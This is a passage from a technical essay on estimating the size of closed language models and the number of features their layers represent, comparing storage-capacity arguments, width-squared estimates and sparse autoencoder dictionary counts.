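
### Inferring the size of closed models

If storage grows with parameters, the number of obscure facts a model knows should indicate its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) used this idea to estimate the size of models whose developers don't publish it. The test began with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from well-known facts to the founding years of small institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Li removed the ambiguous questions, which left 1,311. A model's score is its accuracy averaged over the seven tiers.

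Li tested 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1,600 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line to their scores. With $P$ in billions, it is approximately

$$\text{score} = 0.24 + 0.159 \log_{10} P .$$

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, and the fitted line explains 91 per cent of the variance in scores. Li estimates the size of a closed model by finding the size at which the line matches the model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters.

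This estimate is very uncertain, because one extra percentage point in the score raises the estimated size by about 16 per cent. When Li left out each known model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of predictions were within a factor of two. His 90 per cent interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Above a trillion parameters, the line is based on only two model sizes, those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi models.

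A model's behaviour can also distort the estimate of its size. The method estimates 892 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and only 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, which score the same as wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering, which would multiply its estimated size by twelve.

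An earlier version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. LawrenceC, who also made the quadratic claim, examined that version with another forum user, Sturb, in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that the scoring in the code differed from that in the paper, and that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li removed the penalty in the revised version, which roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.5.

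### What the straight line says about storage

The answers to Li's questions would take up very little of a model's storage, although he presents his estimates as a consequence of storage limits. A founding year takes about 9 bits, so 1,311 such answers contain about 12,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest of his models could hold 270 million bits. The method assumes that the questions are a fair sample of a much larger body of facts, and that different developers train their models on similar text.

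The line also relates the score to the *logarithm* of $P$, whereas the storage law relates the number of facts to $P$ itself. The two are compatible. For example, suppose a model knows the most common facts, up to a number proportional to $P$, and the test has equally many questions from the thousand most common facts, the next nine thousand, the next ninety thousand and so on. Each tenfold increase in $P$ then adds the same number of right answers. But the fit can't show that storage is linear, because a model whose number of known facts grew only like $\sqrt P$ would also produce a straight line, with half the slope.

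The way Li chose the tiers also contributes to the straight line. For example, he put a question in the third tier if a model with 32 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 7.6 billion did not. The reference models for the first five tiers have 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and 1,000 billion parameters, so each is 4 to 15 times larger than the previous one. A score that averages these tiers tends to rise steadily with the logarithm of model size.

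Two other results are more informative about storage in deployed models. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67 per cent of the variance in scores, while the number active on each token explained only 41 per cent. This agrees with the biography experiments. Li also found that newer models didn't know significantly more than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points per month, with a 95 per cent interval from $-0.04$ to $0.33$. The top of that interval is about 4 points a year, roughly the gain from nearly doubling the parameters, so modest progress in storing facts remains possible.

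### Potential and used capacity

The biography experiments gave about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 3.6 for random tokens. One likely reason is that the biography measurement leaves out some of what the model learns. For random sequences, the measurement counts every token the model predicts better than chance. A model trained on biographies must also learn how English sentences are formed and how to retrieve a person's details from their name across many wordings, none of which is counted as stored facts.

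Training time may explain some of the gap too, since Morris and colleagues repeated many of their sequences far more than 1,000 times. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that longer training would raise their figure much. The model sizes and training settings also differed, so it isn't clear how much each cause contributes.

Both numbers describe potential capacity, the most information of a certain kind that training can store in the weights under good conditions. Used capacity is the amount that a particular training run stores. The junk-data experiment shows how much the two can differ. Seven eighths of the text described 100 million other people, so many that the model learned almost nothing about any of them. The junk can't have used up the model's capacity, yet the model stored only a twentieth as much about the useful people as it did without junk. With 1,000 exposures to the useful facts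 instead of 100, storage recovered to about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the weights had room for facts that the shorter training didn't store.

The kind of junk also mattered. Junk that described the same 1,000 people over and over did no harm. Putting a special token before each useful biography also helped, even though the model was given no explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia article.

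Ordinary text resembles the bad conditions more than the good ones, because most distinct facts are rare. Suppose the $k$th most common fact appears a million divided by $k$ times. Then 1,000 facts appear at least 1,000 times, 10,000 appear at least 100 times, and 100,000 appear at least 10 times. Nine tenths of those 100,000 facts appear fewer than 100 times, so a model would probably store them poorly. Li's results suggest that how well a model stores a fact depends on how often the text states that fact, not on how famous its subject is. Models were much more accurate on the names of prominent bridges, museums and similar places than on the years they were founded or opened.

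A model can also forget facts it has learned. Lu and colleagues trained a model on book authors, and it memorised 76 per cent of them. After further training on the longitudes of companies, it remembered none of the book authors. Ordinary pretraining mixes topics, which should make forgetting less severe, but a fact that appears only early on could still be lost.

Skills and facts compete for the same weights. Lu and colleagues found that models memorised fewer facts if they also had to learn to classify product reviews or judge whether one sentence follows from another. This result and the fall in unintended memorisation that *How much can language models memorize?* reports mean that a large model trained on ordinary text may contain much less arbitrary information than 2 bits per parameter, even if the rest of its weights are useful.

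Training on more facts doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to its capacity. According to *Cram Less to Fit More*, models recall fewer facts than their capacity allows whenever the training data contain more information than the models can hold, and the shortfall is larger when some facts are much more common than others. The paper proposes using the training loss to select data with fewer facts, so that the model can learn the remaining ones properly.

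## Turning width and bits into an estimate of the number of features

Estimates of the number of features based on a model's width and stored bits vary widely with the calculation used. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, like Llama 2 70B, they range from 8.5 million to 21 billion. This is roughly the model that the commenters under AIZI's 2024 post had in mind.

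### The estimates in the 2024 thread

The thread discussed whether it made sense to train a dictionary of 34 million latents, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had done in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. LawrenceC guessed that Claude 3 Sonnet was about as large as Llama 70B and squared the width:

$$8{,}192^2 \approx 67 \text{ million}.$$

On this estimate, 34 million latents seemed reasonable. But the calculation assumes the constant in front of the square is 1 and depends on Sonnet's width, which Anthropic hasn't published. AIZI used a prediction market's estimate for the larger Claude 3 Opus to argue that Sonnet had at most a trillion parameters, which at GPT-3's depth would mean a width of at most about 30,000. Squaring that width gives 900 million, while squaring GPT-3's own width gives 151 million.

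Another estimate in the thread starts from the size of the dictionary. It supposes that recovering a model's features takes about as many parameters as the model has. Each latent needs a direction of $d$ numbers in the decoder, so a dictionary with $P$ parameters has room for

$$\frac{P}{d} = \frac{70 \text{ billion}}{8{,}192} \approx 8.5 \text{ million}$$

latents. An autoencoder's encoder is as large as its decoder, and counting both would halve this to 4.3 million.

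The commenter who started from bits thought it plausible that such a model stores about 6 billion bits of memorised information. At 12 bits per feature, enough to pick one of 4,096 possibilities, this gives an estimate of 500 million features.

The commenters had little confidence in these numbers. The one who proposed 500 million features called 12 bits per feature "probably a bit optimistic", presumably because each might carry fewer bits, which would mean more features. The same commenter thought the calculation mostly irrelevant, since sparse autoencoders probably wouldn't work at that level of sparsity. LawrenceC agreed about the autoencoders and thought 6 billion bits was reasonable, though maybe a bit high. LawrenceC also accepted that 500 million features might be reasonable, because autoencoders can't use much of the structure that models exploit. But LawrenceC still defended a weaker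 claim, that finding all the features by scaling up dictionaries would take many more latents than people used to look at.

### Estimates from measured capacity

The storage experiments let us estimate the number of items without guessing how many bits a model memorises. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter with invented biographies, which gives 140 billion bits for a model with 70 billion parameters. Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter with random tokens, which gives 252 billion. At 12 bits per item, the model could hold about 12 billion or 21 billion items.

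Twelve bits is a low estimate for a feature that the model has to compute from other features. In Adler and Shavit's counting argument, the weights have to specify which inputs each AND combines. Identifying one of 67 million features takes 26 bits, so an AND of two features takes 52, and 140 billion bits are enough for about 2.7 billion ANDs.

The 52 bits per AND include those needed to specify the order of the outputs, and requiring a specific order is probably too strict for a whole model. If the outputs can be in any order, each AND takes about 20 bits and the estimate rises to about 7 billion features. The number of features the inputs are drawn from matters less. If each AND could combine any two of the model's roughly two billion features, it would take 62 bits and the estimate would be 2.3 billion.

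| Calculation | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $P/d$ | 8.5 million | Latents in a dictionary with as many parameters as the model |
| $d^2$ | 67 million | Features that one layer might add, roughly |
| 6 billion bits at 12 bits each | 500 million | Items stored, on a guess about how much the model has memorised |
| 140 billion bits at 52 bits each | 2.7 billion | Arbitrary ANDs that all the layers could compute |
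| 140 billion bits at 12 bits each | 12 billion | Small arbitrary items that all the weights could store |
| 252 billion bits at 12 bits each | 21 billion | The same, at the capacity for random tokens |

The table leaves out geometric estimates such as Guha's because they measure room for directions.

### Why the results differ so much

The largest result is about 2,500 times the smallest. The formula behind the storage estimates shows where most of that comes from:

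$$F = \frac{u\,b\,P}{c},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the part of the model one is counting, $b$ is the bits that each can store, $u$ is the share of that capacity in use, and $c$ is the price of one feature in bits.

The estimate of $d^2$ is far below the billions largely because $P$ covers one layer in the first case and the whole model in the second. By the earlier count of ordered ANDs, one layer of this width has room for about 66 million features, close to $d^2$. If every layer added 67 million new features, the whole model would have 5.4 billion, about twice the estimate at 52 bits, so the two calculations roughly agree when both cover all the layers. Layers probably don't all add that many, though, since they may also use their weights to move or sharpen existing features.

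The estimate of 500 million features is lower than the estimate of 12 billion only because the commenter assumed fewer bits. The commenter's six billion bits are 0.09 bits per parameter, or about 4 per cent of the capacity measured with biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li believed that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, and a 70-billion-parameter model could hold 140 billion. Web text contains many other facts, but most of them are rare, and models store rare facts poorly. The commenter's figure is therefore a defensible guess about how many bits a model actually uses, while 140 billion is what training could achieve under good conditions.

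$P/d$ gives a low result because it assumes that each feature takes 8,192 parameters, or 16,384 bits at 2 bits per parameter, as if training had to set every number in the feature's direction. Superposition doesn't require this, because random directions work well and contain no information about what the features mean. Adler and Shavit's construction computes $F$ ANDs with on the order of $F \log^2 F$ parameters. For 67 million features, that is about 325 parameters each with natural logarithms, although the omitted constant could be large. $P/d$ also compares a dictionary for one layer with the parameters of all 80 layers. With the parameters of a single layer, the same rule would give only 107,000 latents.

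The next table starts from the estimate of 2.7 billion and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per parameter | 0.5 gives 670 million | 4 gives 5.4 billion | 8 |
| Capacity in use | 6 billion bits give 115 million | 140 billion bits give 2.7 billion | 23 |
| Layers counted | 1 gives 34 million | 80 give 2.7 billion | 80 |
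| Bits per feature | 16,384 gives 8.5 million | 12 gives 12 billion | 1,365 |

The estimate depends far more on the number of bits each feature takes up than on the other assumptions, and this number has the least evidence behind it. Researchers have measured bits per parameter many times, and their results mostly agree to within a factor of ten, but nobody has measured how many bits a typical feature of a language model takes up.

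A feature that depends on more inputs takes more bits to specify. If it combines ten of 67 million earlier features, naming them takes 260 bits, so 140 billion bits can specify 540 million such features. If it combines a hundred, naming them takes 2,600 bits and the count falls to 54 million. The feature for France may well need this many inputs, since it has to respond to "France", "the French Republic", "the country north of Spain" and many other phrases. For arbitrary features, then, 52 bits seems close to the low end, and the estimates in the billions are probably too high even for a model whose weights store as much information as they can.

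Regular features raise the estimate, because each one takes almost no bits. Their number is limited by the number of neurons or of active features rather than by bits. The table therefore has no row for regular features, and any number in it is at best an estimate of how many arbitrary features there are.

### Why a stored bit is not a piece of a feature

Dividing a model's bits by the number of bits per feature assumes that the bits store features, but many of them may store links between features. Suppose a model knows 20 attributes (such as the founding year) of a million entities (such as universities), and each attribute has 4,096 possible values. Each value takes 12 bits, so the 20 million facts take 240 million bits. The commenter's conversion would turn this into 20 million features.

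The model could express all of these facts with far fewer features. It would need one for each entity (1,000,000), one for each attribute (20) and one for each value of each attribute (81,920), about 1.08 million in total. The conversion therefore overestimates the number of features by a factor of 18. The error grows as the model stores more facts about each entity. With 100 attributes instead of 20, the number of facts would rise to 100 million but the number of features only to about 1.4 million, so the estimate would be too high by a factor of 71.

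The entity features also take up weights, because a model has to recognise a university from its name, and tell it apart from others with similar names, before it can look up the founding year. Recognising an entity from descriptions would take more weights than recognising the simple names in the biography experiments did.

Some bits also go to things other than facts and links between entities. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, those for skills such as reasoning, and those for the language itself. Skills and grammar also involve features, such as the one for an open bracket, but without a list of possible values, we can't calculate how many bits these features use.

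Links make the estimate too high, as do facts that a model stores twice, but regular features make it too low. A count of stored bits is therefore not reliably an upper or a lower limit on the number of features.

### What happens when the width doubles

A good way to test an estimate is to see how it changes for a wider model. Doubling the width to 16,384 while keeping 80 layers increases the parameter count to about 280 billion. To stay at 70 billion parameters, the wider model could have only 20 layers.

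| Calculation | Original model | Double width, 80 layers | Double width, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P/d$ | 8.5 million | 17 million | 4.3 million |
| $d^2$ | 67 million | 268 million | 268 million |
| $d^2$ times the number of layers | 5.4 billion | 21 billion | 5.4 billion |
| 2 bits per parameter, 12 bits per item | 12 billion | 47 billion | 12 billion |
| 2 bits per parameter, two named inputs | 2.7 billion | 10 billion | 2.5 billion |
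| Random directions with overlaps below 0.1 | 780 million | $6 \times 10^{17}$ | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |

If the width doubles at fixed depth, $d^2$ and the storage estimates all grow about fourfold, so this comparison can't distinguish them. (The estimate with two named inputs grows slightly less, because naming one of 268 million features takes 28 bits, up from 26 at the smaller width.) If the width doubles at a fixed number of parameters, $d^2$ still grows fourfold but the storage estimates hardly change.

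The models that Morris and colleagues trained on random tokens provide both tests on a small scale. With 8 layers and 16-bit weights, capacity rose from 1.71 million bits at a width of 64 to 6.49 million at 128 and 25.1 million at 256. Each doubling of the width multiplied capacity by 3.8 or 3.9.

The other test uses six pairs of models from their results. In each pair, one model has twice the width and a quarter of the depth of the other, so both have the same number of parameters in their layers. If capacity followed $d^2$ alone, the wider model would store four times as much. In the two pairs that go from a width of 128 to 256, it stored only 2 and 20 per cent more. The gains were larger in narrower models, up to 91 per cent from 32 to 64, but much of this gain probably comes from the embedding matrix.

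This fits the earlier evidence that storage scales with $P$, so $d^2$ is better read as a figure for one layer. These tests measure stored bits, and the number of features could scale differently if the number of bits per feature changed with width.

$P/d$ is a poor estimate here. When width doubles at fixed depth, the number of parameters grows fourfold but $P/d$ only doubles, and $P/d$ falls by half when a model becomes wider and shallower. Each latent of a wider layer has more numbers in it, which makes a dictionary more expensive to train but doesn't show that the model represents fewer features. $P/d$ may still be a sensible budget for someone paying to train a dictionary.

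### How to make and report an estimate

1. Decide what to count: the features present in the stream at one layer (for a dictionary), or the distinct features that all the layers compute (for a study of the whole model). Say whether regular combinations such as "this word, inside a quotation" count separately.

2. Find the width, the depth and the total number of parameters, including all the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. For closed models, carry the uncertainty through. When the forum critics Benjamin and Lawrence corrected Li's original estimate for GPT-5.5, for example, it fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and they didn't take their own figure as the true size either. An estimate of features based on such a number can't be more precise than the number itself.

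3. Choose the bits per parameter and the share in use. Two bits is a reasonable capacity for facts that training repeats often, and 3.6 for random tokens. Use a lower figure for a model whose developers rounded its weights to 4 bits after training. The share in use needs a separate argument, for example from how many facts the training text repeats often enough.

4. Derive the price from a description of the feature. "It depends on ten of 67 million earlier features" gives 260 bits. A round number such as 12 bits should come with an example of something that costs that much.

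5. Check the result against the geometry. This rarely rules out a count, but it shows how many features can be active together. By the rough rule used earlier for random directions, that number falls from about 57 with 67 million features to about 47 with 2.7 billion.

6. Recalculate with a different price, share and number of layers, and report the range. A single number without its assumptions is close to useless here, since a reader can't tell whether 67 million and 2.7 billion contradict each other.

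For the 70-billion-parameter model, an estimate in this form might read: "Assuming 2 bits per parameter, the weights in all 80 layers have room for about 540 million arbitrary features that each depend on ten others. If the model uses only 6 billion bits, the number is 23 million. Neither figure includes regular features."

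## Comparing the estimate with the features that sparse autoencoders find

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct check on these estimates, because each one produces a list of directions for a layer. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, about half of the 67 million that LawrenceC got by squaring a guessed width. But most of those latents did nothing, and some of the others split features already present in smaller autoencoders.

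### Live and dead latents

Templeton and colleagues trained all three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. They ran each dictionary on 10 million tokens and called a latent dead if it was never active.

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Sonnet may still have had more features to find, since Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents. Their test also counts some working latents as dead, because a latent that is active once in 100 million tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million.

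Twelve million live latents are 18 per cent of 67 million. If Sonnet were as wide as GPT-3, they would be 8 per cent of the square of its width. We can't use either percentage to test the estimate, because Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's width.

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features, but thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of finding them all. One reason was that Sonnet could list every London borough and name streets in many of them, while the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computing power than it took to train Sonnet.

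If they were short by a factor of 100, the middle layer would hold about 1.2 billion features, more than the square of the largest width that AIZI considered possible. That wouldn't break the limit from the counting argument, because the residual stream there also carries features from all the earlier layers. Forty layers that each added 67 million features would supply 2.7 billion.

Later dictionaries don't settle the matter either. In 2025 Anthropic used about 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, but spread them over all the model's layers. The public dictionaries for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, stop at about a million latents per layer. The smallest Gemma 2 model has a width of 2,304. The square of that is 5.3 million, so a million latents is about a fifth of it.

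### How rare a concept can be

Templeton and colleagues also studied which concepts have their own latent. They took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave Sonnet a prompt ending with each name and recorded the five most active latents. Sonnet then described what activates each of these latents, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

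Common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones hardly ever did. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

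The rule doesn't include the model's width. If Sonnet's middle layer holds a limited number of features, the rule must fail at some dictionary size, because there would be no new features for a larger dictionary to add. Once Templeton and colleagues adjusted for the number of live latents, the three dictionaries followed nearly the same curve, with no sign of a ceiling up to 12 million. This is weak evidence that the layer has at least millions of features, because the test covers a few hundred familiar words and doesn't show what the other latents do.

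A latent may be missing because Sonnet has no such feature or because the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of it. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, because they trained the autoencoders on text much like Sonnet's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The borough example suggests that the autoencoder at least sometimes misses features that Sonnet has. A model can also represent a concept without giving it a separate feature. As Templeton and colleagues point out, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together are enough to identify New York City. A list of the concepts a model can represent could therefore be much longer than a complete list of its features.

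The rule also means that large dictionaries take a lot of compute to train. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training tokens. If each feature has to appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents, so compute grows with the square of the number of latents. A dictionary for one layer with 67 million live latents would have 5.7 times as many as Anthropic's largest, so training it would take about 33 times as much compute.

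### Splitting and stitching

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary divide a concept more finely, and others cover new concepts. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes near those for San Francisco landmarks, and the smallest had no counterpart nearby.

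To measure how common each case is, Bussmann and Leask trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small (*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*). They compared the direction of each latent in a larger dictionary with every direction in a smaller one, and called the latent novel if the highest cosine similarity (the dot product of the two directions after each is scaled to length 1) was 0.7 or less. Compared with the 768-latent dictionary, the 1,536-latent one had 657 novel latents, or 43 per cent of its total, though the paper's introduction gives about 35 per cent. The larger dictionary has only 768 extra latents, so most of the growth at this size went into new directions.

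Bussmann and Leask checked the distinction by adding latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, one at a time. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 reduced the reconstruction error. Of the 879 similar ones, 598 increased it, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, which was then added to the reconstruction twice. The other 281 similar latents reduced the error, so the threshold of 0.7 does not separate the groups cleanly, and Bussmann and Leask call it somewhat arbitrary.

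They then stitched several dictionaries together. They started with the 768 latents of the smallest, went through the larger ones in order, and kept each latent whose similarity to every latent already collected was below 0.7. Together, the dictionaries with up to 49,152 latents contain 97,536 latents, of which 40,214 were kept. The stitched dictionary reconstructed the layer better than the single dictionary with 98,304 latents, though partly because it used many more latents at once.

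The number of distinct directions was therefore still rising when it reached 52 times the width of GPT-2 small. The square of that width is 589,824, six times the size of the largest dictionary, so the dictionaries were much too small to show a limit at the square. The reconstruction error was also still falling, by 5 to 9 per cent with each of the last three doublings. Even with larger dictionaries, a count of directions with similarity below 0.7 might never level off, because 768 dimensions have room for far more such directions than GPT-2 could have features.

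In reply to a comment, the authors gave an example of splitting that, like the circle in the first section, involves weekdays. The smallest dictionary had a single weekday latent, while the one with 49,152 latents had a latent for each day and others that covered several days. The extra latents don't show that GPT-2 has more features.

Splitting also makes it hard to tell whether a latent from one dictionary has survived in another. A reader of Anthropic's paper checked 22 safety-related latents listed from the smallest dictionary and found related ones for only 7 of them in the list from the largest. The reader concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a consistent set of features. But the paper presented its lists as examples. A commenter was 80 per cent confident that a search of the full dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the other 15, and the reader agreed that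 the lists might be incomplete. Without such a search, which only Anthropic could do, the tally is weak evidence that the features are inconsistent.

### Curved features that absorb latents

The latents in a longer dictionary could also represent very few features between them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines what happens when some features are manifolds, meaning their values lie on a curve or surface in several dimensions, as the days of the week lie on a circle.

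They treat training as a problem of sharing out latents. Suppose feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and the autoencoder's loss on it is $L_i(n_i)$ if it gets $n_i$ latents. With $N$ latents in total, training should minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{where } \sum_i n_i = N .$$

If a feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent represents it and a second latent adds nothing. A dictionary of $N$ latents would then find the $N$ most common features, which is consistent with Anthropic's rule about rare concepts.

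A circle can take up many more latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they increased the number of latents from 4 to 8 to 24, with each latent covering a shorter arc. If the circle appears often enough in the data, adding latents to it can reduce the total loss more than using them for a rare new feature.

In one of their simulations, the most common feature is a manifold whose loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and all the others are on-or-off features with frequencies $p_i = p_1 i^{-1.5}$. One more latent on the manifold reduces the loss by about $p_1 \beta n^{-\beta-1}$, while a first latent on feature $i$ reduces it by about $p_i$. The dictionary stops finding new features when the two gains are equal:

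$$i^{-1.5} = \beta\, n^{-\beta-1} .$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 million latents, this gives $i \approx 3.4$ million. The simulation, which used a small $\beta$, found about 3 million features with 100 million latents. Nearly all the other latents, about 97 million, were on the one manifold.

Michaud and colleagues also solved the case in which every feature is a manifold with the same $\beta$ and frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

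$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as long finds only five times as many features. The loss follows a smooth power law in both cases, so steady improvement in reconstruction is not evidence that a longer dictionary is finding new features at the same rate.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real dictionaries, and it isn't clear that it does. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, low enough for it to happen. But on a hollow sphere the feature always has the same strength. When they let the strength vary, so that points lay at different distances from the centre, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A circle would then absorb only about four latents, however many the dictionary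 had. They think varying strength is more realistic, and this seems the best reason to expect that manifolds don't absorb most of a dictionary.

The value of $\alpha$ for real features is even less certain. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma 2 dictionaries by how often they were active, measured slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because the slope in their own formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless case. Both readings assume that each latent corresponds to one feature, which is itself in doubt.

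Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct signs of the problem in the Gemma 2 dictionaries. If many latents cover one small circle, their directions should be nearly parallel, but few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to another, but in the one they examined closely, the neighbours were all dead. Many of the surviving latents responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have begun to cover a manifold there before the sparsity penalty made the extra latents go dead.

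### Effective features

If the length of a dictionary is arbitrary, one alternative is to weight each latent by how much the layer uses it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. The number of effective features is then the exponential of their entropy:

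$$F_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activation count as 4 effective features. If one latent has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the four count as about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret the effective number of features as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference.

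Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. The count from a sparse autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with the count from the networks' own weights. This correlation supports using the measure to compare networks more than it supports the absolute counts. In another test, they trained dictionaries of many sizes on a network with 64 neurons. As the dictionary grew, the number of effective features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak. They therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical dictionary settings.

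For the MLP in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model with a width of 512, they report 21,000 active latents but only 5,600 effective features. (The caption of one of their figures gives 10,000 for the same layer.) The square of the width is 262,144, and the method couldn't have returned that number even if the layer had that many features. The number of effective features can never exceed the number of latents, and the public Pythia-70M dictionaries they used have 32,768. The result is therefore weaker evidence against an estimate of that size than it first appears.

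Rare features also hardly affect the measure. Suppose a layer has a million features and the $k$th most used has a share proportional to $1/k$. The formula gives about 11,000 effective features, but a complete dictionary would need a million entries. The effective number is therefore a better measure of how evenly a layer uses its features than of how many it has.

### Causal dimensionality

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, count only what affects the model's output. They start from the Jacobian for a single input, $J$, a matrix that gives the change in each output score for a small change in each coordinate of the layer. They average $J^\top J$ over many inputs, divide each eigenvalue of the average by the sum of the eigenvalues, and define the causal dimensionality, $\kappa$, as the exponential of the entropy of the resulting values. Roughly,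 $\kappa$ is the number of independent directions in which a change to the layer affects the output.

Calculating this matrix exactly would have taken too much computation, so they estimated $\kappa$ from dictionaries of seven sizes for layer 12 of the smallest Gemma 2 model. They scored every latent by its approximate effect on the model's predictions. They set the threshold so that the top 2 per cent of latents in the smallest dictionary passed, and kept it fixed after that.

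| Latents in the dictionary | Latents above the threshold |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 |
| 32,768 | 240 |
| 65,536 | 171 |
| 131,072 | 532 |
| 262,144 | 488 |
| 524,288 | 763 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 |

The number of latents active on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, but the number above the causal threshold grew only 4.35-fold. This is reasonable evidence that most of the extra latents have little effect on the model's output for ordinary text. However, the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold one tenth as high, the number above it grew 21-fold, and Sarkar and Deka report that the result failed their preregistered robustness test.

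They fitted the last four rows with a curve that levels off and estimated $\kappa$ at about 1,990, or 86 per cent of the layer's width. The 95 per cent interval runs from 545 to 5,130, even though $\kappa$ can't exceed the width of 2,304. The last doubling of the dictionary nearly doubled the count, so the table gives little reason to expect levelling off, and the estimated ceiling seems to come mostly from the choice of curve.

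Sarkar and Deka also emphasise that a Gemma 2 model with about 3.5 times as many parameters had the same count, 328. As they acknowledge, this equality follows from the method. They set a new threshold for the larger model at its own top 2 per cent, and 2 per cent of 16,384 rounds to 328. The two models' scores had similarly shaped distributions, but that doesn't show whether a larger model has more features.

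Even a precise value of $\kappa$ couldn't test the quadratic estimate, because $\kappa$ counts dimensions and would be at most 2,304 whether the layer had three thousand features or five million. The number of latents above the threshold isn't limited in this way, and it reached 28,801 in another set of dictionaries, in which more latents could be active at once as the dictionary grew. But rare features have little chance of passing the threshold. The experiment used 200 prompts of at most 512 tokens, about 100,000 tokens in all, so a concept that appears once in a million tokens would probably never have come up.

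### Dictionaries that stay close to random

All these counts assume that training has found directions that the model uses. In 2026, researchers tested this assumption by keeping some dictionaries' directions close to their random starting values. These dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard quality tests.

The causal counts have a similar weakness. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the decoder of their smallest dictionary with random directions, 225 latents still passed the threshold, down from 328. When they instead replaced the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, with a random one, the count rose to 3,040. It rose because almost every latent was now active at some point, not because the encoder had found more features.

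Trained dictionaries may still be useful despite these results. Templeton and colleagues found that increasing the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum made Sonnet claim to be the bridge, which would be a strange coincidence if the latent's direction were unrelated to how the model represents the bridge. But a good average score isn't enough to count every latent as a feature. If a million latents pass a test and 900,000 would pass with nearly random directions, the test supports at most a small part of the count. A convincing count needs a comparison between trained and nearly random directions at every dictionary size.

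### What could refute the estimate

The square of the width can be read as a limit on the number of features or as an estimate of it, and a low count would be evidence against only the estimate. If a layer of width 8,192 turned out to have only 100,000 features, the counting argument would still hold, but 67 million would be far too high an estimate of how long its dictionary should be.

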